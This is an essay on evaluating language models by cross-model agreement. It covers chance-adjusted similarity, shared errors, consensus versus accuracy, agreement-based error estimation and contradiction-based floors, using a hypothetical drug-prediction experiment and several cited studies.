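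Goel and colleagues instead ask whether two models agree more than their accuracy would lead one to expect. If $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement between independent models with the same accuracies, their chance-adjusted similarity is

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

With four options, the formula given earlier for multiple-choice tests gives an expected agreement of 0.55² + 0.45²/3 = 0.37 under the short prompt and 0.60² + 0.40²/3 = 0.41 under the detailed one. The short prompt's score is therefore close to zero (0.05), which means the models agree about as often as independent models would. The detailed prompt's score is 0.66.

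Cohen's kappa would not work here, because it needs categories that mean the same thing throughout, and option C in one question is unrelated to option C in the next. Goel and colleagues' formula can also use the probabilities that models assign to each option. If one model gives two options 49% and 51% and another gives them 51% and 49%, the models choose different answers even though their probabilities are nearly the same. Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that among 130 models, the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes. Raw agreement could not have shown this, since accurate models agree more often anyway.

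Models that find the same questions easy will agree more than chance predicts, so a high score can occur without shared errors. The evaluator should split the excess agreement into shared correct answers and shared wrong ones. Under the detailed prompt, independent models would both be right on 36 questions and share a wrong answer on about 5. The actual models were both right on 52 and shared a wrong answer on 28, so shared errors account for about 23 of the 39 extra agreements.

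This baseline assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over the options. Real models usually give one wrong answer more often than the others, so some agreement is expected. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this contributes to agreement when a single model answers the same question many times. They took batches of 32 or 50 answers in which the most common answer was wrong, and recorded that answer's share of the batch. They then simulated batches of independent answers, first with wrong answers spread evenly and then with the model's own tendencies for that question, estimated from its other batches. The table shows how much of the observed agreement each simulation reproduced.

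| Simulation | GPT-4.1 models, GPQA | GPT-4.1 models, AIME | Five open models, both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers spread evenly | 43–55% | 34–45% | 43–67% |
| Model's own preferences | 81–93% | 59–78% | 100–106% |

For the open models, preferences explained all of the agreement (values above 100% come from estimation error). Zhang and colleagues call this part of the agreement mechanical, because answers drawn independently from the same preferences would produce it. It could still be harmful, since this doesn't explain why the model prefers a wrong answer, and training could be the cause.

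Fifty-three people each wrote their own prompts for the GPT-4.1 answers, so differences between prompts may explain the unexplained part. A third simulation, in which preferences varied between batches, more than accounted for that part on the AIME questions.

An evaluator can also measure directly how well agreement predicts accuracy. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, drew each dataset as a chart in eight styles and asked three models that can read images a question about it. The right answer was the same for every style, so they could check whether a model's most common answer was more likely to be right when more of its eight answers matched. They used AUROC, the probability that a question answered correctly shows more agreement than one answered wrongly, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means agreement is useless as a sign of correctness,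 and 1 means it is a perfect sign. The models scored 0.86 to 0.91.

In the 100-question example, the models agree on 62% of the questions that the first model gets right under the short prompt, and on 13% of those it gets wrong. Under the detailed prompt, these figures are 87% and 70%. The AUROC falls from 0.74 to 0.58, so agreement is a much weaker indicator of whether the first model is right.

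Khanbayov and Kurban also show when high agreement can guarantee a right answer. If a model's most common wrong answer never makes up more than $1/L$ of its wrong answers, no wrong answer can make up more than $1/L$ of all its answers, so any answer above that share must be right. They estimated $L$ for each question the models got wrong, and the median was 1.33 to 1.50, which would put the threshold at 67% to 75%. However, a threshold based on the median guarantees nothing, because errors were more concentrated on about half of those questions and a wrong answer could have passed it.

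A good AUROC also doesn't mean that a change has improved the model. When the researchers trained one model on its own majority answers, its agreement rose in all five runs on chart types outside the training data, while the accuracy of its majority answers fell by 10 to 27 percentage points. Yet the AUROC on those charts rose slightly in every run. AUROC measures only how well agreement ranks right answers above wrong ones, so evaluators should report accuracy with it.

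### A procedure for comparing two prompts

1. Change one feature of the prompt at a time. Yao and colleagues changed several at once, so nobody can tell which of them raised agreement. A single feature may be responsible for most of an effect. Of the 14 features of chart style that Khanbayov and Kurban examined, the plotting library caused more than twice as much disagreement as any other.

2. Check that the change took effect. In an earlier version of the chart study, a space in a folder name broke one of the two plotting libraries, and the software used the other one for every image. The main source of variation had disappeared without any error message, and one of the study's main comparisons came out the opposite way for all three models. In a drug experiment, the evaluator should read a sample of the final prompts and check that the models followed the instructions on format and length.

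3. Fix the number of answers. If every list has five drugs, the Dice score between two models is simply the share of drugs they have in common, which can be compared directly with precision. Otherwise, the evaluator should report list size, precision and recall together, because recall limits how high the Dice score against the reference can go. Longer lists may also contain weaker answers. In the study by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact in a five-part request to 30% for the fifth, though the later facts may have been harder. A fixed number has a cost, since a model that knows only two treatments may invent three more, so it helps to run some questions without the limit.

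Yes-or-no questions need a similar adjustment. Gorbett and colleagues found that pairs of models jointly accepted 30.2% of false claims. When they adjusted the threshold for a "yes" so that the models accepted fewer claims overall, the rate fell to 13.3%, so more than half of the joint acceptance came from a general tendency to say yes.

4. Sort the agreed answers into supported, contradicted and not covered. Suppose that of the 28 agreed answers marked wrong under the detailed prompt, the reference contradicts 8 and does not cover 20, while under the short prompt it contradicts 2 and does not cover 4. The reliability of an agreed answer is then between 65% and 90% for the detailed prompt and between 85% and 95% for the short one. These ranges overlap, so the fall might not be real, and the evaluator needs experts to judge the uncovered answers without knowing their source.

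Rayeed and colleagues used categories that would make this sorting more informative for drugs. Their judge classified sentences by the relationship they described: the drug treats the disease, patients with the disease must not take the drug, the drug may cause or worsen the disease, or none of these. If a language model does the sorting, it should be given the reference, because Goel and colleagues found that models judging from their own knowledge gave higher marks to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy.

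5. Read the agreed errors. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examined 134 cases in which a small reasoning model, interrupted partway through a mathematics problem, had repeatedly given the same wrong answer. In only 25% had it really settled on that answer. In 57% it was still working, and in the other 19% the error came from the output format. In a drug experiment, a wrong code for the right drug would similarly look like a shared medical error.

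6. Compare shared errors with a baseline. Under the detailed prompt in the example, 28 shared errors are about five times the number expected from independent models, whereas under the short prompt, 6 are slightly fewer than expected. The evaluator should report the rate as well as the ratio. In one of the experiments in *JuryProbe* (2026), which tested panels of models on claims containing deliberate errors, false consensus was 55 times the baseline but still affected only 0.3% of the claims.

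A useful baseline for drug lists is the overlap between one model's list for a disease and the other model's list for an unrelated disease. This overlap must come from something other than the disease, such as a shared tendency to name famous drugs. Rayeed and colleagues similarly paired each drug with three unrelated diseases to see how often a match occurred by coincidence.

7. Pair the results by question and give intervals. The rise from 34 to 52 jointly correct answers could mean that the models kept all 34 and gained 18, or that they lost all 34 and gained 52 others. McNemar's test considers only the questions whose result changed. It gives p < 0.0001 in the first case and about 0.07 in the second, although the totals are the same.

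Pairing can also make estimates more precise. If the 40 original agreements stay unchanged, the 95% interval for the fall in reliability is about 10 to 30 percentage points, compared with 5 to 35 if the evaluator treats the two prompts as separate samples. When the answers are lists, the evaluator should calculate intervals by resampling whole diseases, because the drugs a model names for one disease are not independent.

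### Control items with no valid answer

The evaluator should also include some questions that have no right answer. If models give the same answer to one of these, their agreement cannot come from shared knowledge.

In *Shared Imagination* (2024), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues had 13 models, now obsolete, write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts in subjects such as physics and law, and mark one option for each as "correct". The models then answered all the questions in new sessions. They picked the marked option 54% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. When the model writing a question had first written a textbook paragraph about the concept, the figure rose to 86%, even though the models answering it never saw the paragraph.

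Longer questions also produced more matches. Extra detail can therefore raise agreement when there is nothing to know, as Yao and colleagues suspected in the drug experiment.

Some of this agreement came from clues in the options. For most of the models that wrote the questions, the "correct" option was the longest in more than half of the questions based on a paragraph. But choosing the longest option would not have reached 86%, and the researchers did much worse than the models when they guessed the answers to 340 questions. An evaluator who asks a model to name drugs without offering options avoids these clues.

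For the drug experiment, the controls could be invented disease codes, but the codes must not hint at a treatment. ICD-9-CM has no code 250.07, for example, but everything under 250 is diabetes, so two models that answer "insulin" have made a reasonable guess. A code outside every existing category would be better. Prompts that name the disease need an invented name with no medical roots, because a name ending in "-itis" suggests inflammation and therefore steroids.

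The evaluator should count refusals separately, because two models that both say a fictional disease does not exist are both correct. A detailed prompt could also change how often models refuse. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, Claude 3 Opus answered 44% of the plain questions but 87% of those based on a paragraph. Every prompt, including those that require JSON, should allow the model to say that the code or disease does not exist. The evaluator can then report how often the models gave an answer and how often those answers matched. Some models will still invent treatments. When the researchers added an option saying that the concept didn't exist, models often failed to choose it, even for concepts they could identify as fictional when asked directly.

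If the detailed prompt raises agreement on the controls, the added detail has strengthened a shared prior. If it raises agreement only on real diseases, the models are responding to the disease, though their answers may still be wrong.

### A study that would test the trade-off

A proper test of the trade-off could use 400 real diseases and 100 invented ones. Every prompt would ask for five drugs that treat the disease, which two of the original three prompts failed to make clear. The prompts would differ in four features:

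- whether they name the disease or give only its code
- whether they define "treats"
- whether they exclude drug classes
- whether they require JSON

The 16 combinations include, for each feature, eight pairs of prompts that differ only in that feature. The researchers could therefore estimate each feature's effect and see whether it depends on the other features.

Four current models from different companies would answer each prompt five times, producing 160,000 answers. They would not have web search, so they could not agree by finding the same page. A program would match the drugs by name, and experts would judge a random sample of the drugs the models agreed on, without knowing their source. A smaller set of questions without the five-drug limit would show how each feature changes the length of the lists.

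Several explanations could be partly true at once, but they predict different results:

| Explanation of the trade-off | Expected result as prompts become more detailed |
|---|---|
| Shorter lists | The trade-off appears without the five-drug limit and disappears with it |
| Gaps in the reference | Experts judge most of the agreed drugs missing from the reference to be real treatments |
| Less random variation | Each model's agreement with itself rises about as much as its agreement with other models |
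| Shared errors | A growing share of agreed drugs are ones that experts judge to be wrong |
| A stronger shared prior | Agreement also rises on invented diseases and between lists for unrelated diseases |

The number of diseases matters more than the number of runs, because repeating a question does not show how the models would do on other diseases. If the results varied as much as in the 100-question example, 400 diseases would give a 95% interval of about ±5 percentage points for the change in reliability. With the 30 diseases in the original experiment, the interval would be about ±19 points, so even a fall from 85% to 70% could be due to chance.

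With 16 prompts and six pairs of models, some comparisons would show a trade-off by chance. The researchers should therefore choose one main comparison before collecting any answers. For example, they could compare the reliability of the drugs both models agree on between the least and most detailed prompts, averaged over all six pairs.

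## What can be detected without reference answers?

Without an answer key, an evaluator can often tell which of several models is most accurate, and can sometimes prove that two models share an error. But the evaluator can't put a useful upper limit on how many of the agreed answers are wrong without checking some of them or assuming something about how the models' errors are related.

### When agreement tracks accuracy

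*Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (Wasif, Sandhu and Hu, 2026) tested four chatbots on an eye chart for people who cannot read letters. The chart shows capital Es facing left, right, up or down, and the reader says which way each one points. The researchers ran Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini in a fast mode and a slower reasoning mode, for eight combinations. They took the most common answer for each letter as the consensus, then compared how often each combination matched the consensus with how often it was right.

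The two figures were almost the same. In fast mode, they were 97.2% and 97.0% for GPT, 67.7% and 64.1% for Grok, and 44.2% and 43.0% for Gemini. The correlation across the eight combinations was 0.998, so an evaluator could have ranked the combinations almost perfectly without an answer key.

This worked because the consensus was nearly always correct. GPT's fast mode differed from the consensus on 2.8% of letters and from the truth on 3.0%, so the consensus was wrong on at most about 5.8%. Yet all four models agreed on only 31.8% of letters in fast mode. Wrong answers rarely won the vote because the models made different mistakes. Claude's wrong answers were usually "down", while Gemini's and Grok's were usually "right".

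Consensus is unreliable when the models share a bias. On the chart where every E faces right, all the models scored at least 88%, but a model that always answered "right" would have scored 100%. Wasif and colleagues warn that on this chart consensus and accuracy would match for the wrong reason. The correlation is also slightly too high because each combination's own answers helped form the consensus.

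*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) found a smaller benefit on a harder task. Seven models judged whether each of ten articles on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria. The researchers scored the models on the items where two human reviewers agreed. The majority answer from five runs of one model matched the reviewers on 89.2% of items. A vote among three different models matched them on 92.1%, and a vote among five on 93.3%. Using five models instead of five runs of one model therefore added about seven matches on the roughly 182 items.

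The majority answer was also more reliable when more runs agreed on it. When a model gave the same answer in all five runs, it matched the reviewers 93.2% of the time. This fell to 65.0% when the runs split four to one and 55.2% when they split three to two. All these figures leave out the 21% of items on which the reviewers disagreed, which were probably the hardest.

Liu found that a vote among different models is more accurate when their errors are less correlated. However, agreement among repeated answers from one model can be a better guide to whether the chosen answer is right than agreement among different models, even when the single model's chosen answer is right less often.

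Romanov and colleagues also had models copy measurements from old papers on a heart-muscle protein and compared the results with a published table. Almost all the models differed from the table in the same places, and the table turned out to contain errors, including a wrong temperature and misplaced magnesium values. The reference in the drug experiment may also have contained errors, but in both cases agreement between models was not enough to confirm them without checking the papers.

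Agreement is a much weaker sign of correctness on difficult questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers from three sizes of GPT-4.1 to graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics, with 50 answers per question in each run. The rank correlation between how often a model repeated its most common answer and whether that answer was right ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the science results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The mid-sized model repeated its answers less often and was slightly more accurate.

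A second model can help detect errors without reference answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) had a second model process the first model's answer without writing one of its own. Signals from the second model predicted errors better than the first model's own uncertainty on three tests. However, this method can't detect an error that is equally plausible to both models. In an exploratory check, Ding found that GPT and Claude models chose some of the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance.

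### Estimating error rates from agreement

The Dawid–Skene method estimates each model's accuracy from how the models' answers agree. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority answer, and estimates each model's accuracy from how often the model gives that answer. It then recalculates the most probable answers, giving more weight to the models that seem more accurate, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing.

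For three models and yes-or-no questions, the simplest version has an exact solution. Let $c_i$ be the accuracy of model $i$, and $a_{ij}$ the share of questions on which models $i$ and $j$ agree. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if their errors are independent,

$$a_{ij} = c_i c_j + (1-c_i)(1-c_j), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad 2a_{ij} - 1 = (2c_i - 1)(2c_j - 1)$$

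Multiplying the equations for two of the pairs and dividing by the third leaves only one unknown:

$$(2c_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12} - 1)(2a_{13} - 1)}{2a_{23} - 1}$$

The right-hand side contains only agreement rates, which can be measured without an answer key. If the models are better than chance, the evaluator can solve for each model's accuracy.

The next table shows what happens when the errors are correlated. In each row, the three models are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation.

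| True accuracy | Error correlation | Agreement between two models | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 68% | 80% |
| 80% | 0.5 | 84% | 91% |
| 70% | 0.7 | 87% | 93% |

The estimate is exact when the models' errors are independent. In the second row, the errors overlap more and the estimate rises by 11 points, although accuracy is the same. In the third row, accuracy falls by 10 points while the estimate rises by 13. If a more explicit prompt moved three models from the first row to the third, it would reproduce the trade-off seen in the drug experiment, and the Dawid–Skene method would show a large improvement.

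The method fails in this way with real models. Gorbett and colleagues used it to estimate an upper limit on false agreement for pairs of models. When they checked these limits against the models' written answers, the true rate was higher than the limit in 132 of 379 combinations of model pair and dataset.

The method is still useful for deciding how much weight to give each model. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) combined nine small models' answers to 1,560 questions. With equal weights, the combined answer was right 71.4% of the time. Weights from a version of Dawid–Skene raised this to 76.9%, about the same as weights based on labelled questions (76.2%). But the method's average confidence was 99.1%, probably in part because it counted every agreeing model as independent evidence. An evaluator could use it to choose between the nine models, but not to estimate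 how often they were wrong.

Without the independence assumption, the models' answers provide no information about what share of the claims is true. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (Chen, Rambachan and Tamer, 2026) proves this for models that label claims as true or false and whose errors may depend on each other in any way. The models might respond to true and false claims in exactly the same way, in which case any set of answers fits any share from 0% to 100%. Assuming that the models accept true claims at least as often as false ones does not help, because the two rates could still be equal.

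### Contradictions that prove a shared error

Gorbett and colleagues avoid the independence assumption by looking for contradictions. They ask each model separately about two complementary claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and the evaluator does not need to know which. If two models each accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The *consistency floor* is the share of claim pairs where this happens, and it gives a guaranteed minimum for the rate of false agreement.

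In their example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. The floor on false agreement is therefore 6%, while the actual rate is 10%.

The other four shared errors can't be detected without reference answers. If both models wrongly accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers are consistent and look just like those of two models that know which number is larger. Without labels, an evaluator can say only that false agreement lies between the floor and the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim. This upper limit is nearly useless because it is far too high. For written answers, its median was 71% to 94% depending on the dataset, while actual false agreement was 2% to 33%.

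The researchers tested 15 open models, from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of claims about simple facts, popular misconceptions, reading passages and film reviews. Four of the datasets could supply complementary pairs. For written answers, the floor detected 71% to 98% of false agreement, but mainly because many of the models answered yes to almost anything. When the researchers raised the threshold for a yes, the floor detected 30% to 78%.

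Pairing models from different families did little to reduce the errors that the floor misses. With one method of reading the models' activations, this pairing lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Correlation accounts for only about half of false agreement, and the rest depends on how accurate the models are. On the reading passages, the least correlated pair had a false agreement rate of 12.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best pair, because its models were less accurate.

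Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that two models accept. It used the models' activations, so it would not work on commercial models that provide only text. Its AUROC was 0.82 on datasets it had been trained on, but between 0.64 and 0.66 on others. On the dataset of simple facts, reviewing the 10% of agreed claims it ranked most suspicious found 78% of the shared errors when it had been trained on that dataset, and 38% when it had been trained on the others. In some cases it did worse than chance.

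An evaluator could apply the consistency floor to the drug experiment by turning each drug the models agree on into two opposing claims, such as "Digoxin treats essential hypertension" and "Digoxin does not treat essential hypertension". The claims would have to define "treats". Otherwise a model could accept both claims about metoprolol without error, by taking the first to mean "doctors prescribe it" and the second to mean "it is not a first choice".

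### How a unanimous answer came about

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) examines how a medical question-answering system reaches agreement. The system takes eight answers from a single model, mainly Qwen3-8B. If the answers differ, it retrieves medical documents and asks the model again, stopping when all eight answers agree or after eight rounds.

On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, all eight answers agreed in the first round for 59% of questions. Of those 746 unanimous answers, 100 (13.4%) were wrong. On a harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Agreement that took longer to form was less reliable, with an error rate of 58% for questions the system settled in the fourth round. The prompts for the later rounds may have contributed to this, because they showed the model its earlier answers and told it to respond "towards lower entropy"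 (with less uncertainty). By the end, the level of agreement was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.51).

One test of unanimous first-round answers was to retrieve documents that argued against them and ask the model again. Across three sets of questions, this changed the majority answer in 14% to 27% of cases where it had been wrong and 3% to 6% of cases where it had been right. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without documents changed none of the MedQA answers, so the documents caused the changes.

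The test is useful but misses most errors, since at least 73% of the wrong answers did not change. Right answers are also much more common than wrong ones, so most of the answers that change may have been right. When Wang and colleagues supplied the opposing documents on MedQA with a neutral instruction, 12.0% of the 100 wrong answers changed (12 answers), as did 3.6% of the 646 right answers (about 23).

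Their system combines this test with a measure of whether the eight explanations support each other, and abstains when the score is too low. The researchers set the cutoff so that the error rate among answered questions should stay below 15%. On MedQA, the system answered 55% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong, compared with 13.4% if it had answered every unanimous question. Setting the cutoff required labelled questions. With the original number of labels, the researchers could not guarantee an error rate below 10% for any of the unanimous questions, and with more labels they could do so for only 22% of them.

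### What a more explicit prompt could hide

A more explicit prompt may remove contradictions without removing errors, in which case checks that rely on contradictions would detect fewer of those errors. This is an inference, because none of these studies measured how the consistency floor changes with the prompt.

Suppose that in the 100-pair example, a more detailed prompt stops both models from contradicting themselves. In the six pairs where they had accepted both claims, they now reject the false claim in two and the true claim in four. The other four shared errors are unchanged. The floor falls from 6% to 0%, so an evaluator without labels would conclude that the new prompt had removed all the detectable shared errors, but false agreement has fallen only from 10% to 8%.

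The best support for this comes from Gorbett and colleagues' probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They trained some probes on one claim from each pair and others on both, which pushed the second group towards consistent answers. In seven of eight comparisons, the floor caught a smaller share of false agreement for probes trained on both claims. On the reading passages, for example, it caught 62% for one type of probe trained on single claims and 37% for the same type trained on both. Training a probe is different from rewording a prompt, but adding a definition or a decision rule to a prompt could also make a model's answers more consistent.

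The eye-chart study shows that an explicit rule can lower accuracy in a way that a consistency check would miss. Half of its prompts included a rule for working out which way an E faces from the position of its vertical stroke. The rule raised Grok's accuracy by 25 points in fast mode, hardly affected GPT's, and lowered Claude's and Gemini's by 8 to 13 points. On the charts where every letter faces the same way, Claude's main answer was the same with and without the rule, so a check for changed answers on those charts would have found nothing. The comparison with the consensus might have revealed the lower accuracy, but Wasif and colleagues report that comparison only for prompts with and without the rule combined.

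Longer instructions do not always weaken the signal. In Ding's data, prompts that asked the mid-sized model to reason step by step raised the accuracy of its majority answers on science questions from 52% to 58%, but barely changed its agreement with itself. Among the answers it repeated at least 80% of the time, the share that was wrong fell from 39% to 28%. Those prompts did not specify the question any further, so they don't directly test the effect of a more explicit question. Still, they show why an evaluator can't assume that fewer contradictions are a bad sign either. A clear definition may remove contradictions by correcting the misunderstanding that caused them.

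### What a small labelled sample adds

Experts can estimate how many of the answers that models agree on are true by checking a random sample of them. Suppose a panel of models unanimously accepts 6,000 out of 10,000 claims. Without labels, anywhere from none to all of those 6,000 could be false. If experts check 200 of them at random and find 170 true, the evaluator can be 95% confident that at least 80% of the 6,000 are true, which leaves at most about 1,200 false. A bound derived by Chen, Rambachan and Tamer then implies that at least 48% of all 10,000 claims are true (80% of the 60% that the panel accepted).

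The sample that experts check has to be random. If they check only the answers that a detector or a contradiction flags, they will find errors faster but will not learn how common errors are among the rest.

Each prompt also needs its own labelled sample, because a new prompt can change which answers the models agree on and how many of those are wrong. Labels from one setting may not carry over to another, as the detector's poor results on new datasets show. When Wang and colleagues pooled labelled questions from two medical tests, they could no longer guarantee any of the error rates they tried, because unanimous answers were wrong more often on one test than on the other.

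With 200 checked answers per prompt and a reliability of around 80%, the 95% interval for the difference between two prompts is about ±8 percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a fall in reliability from 85% to 65%, as in the earlier 100-question example, but not a fall of 5 points. Experts would have to judge 400 answers in total, far fewer than the thousands a full answer key might require.
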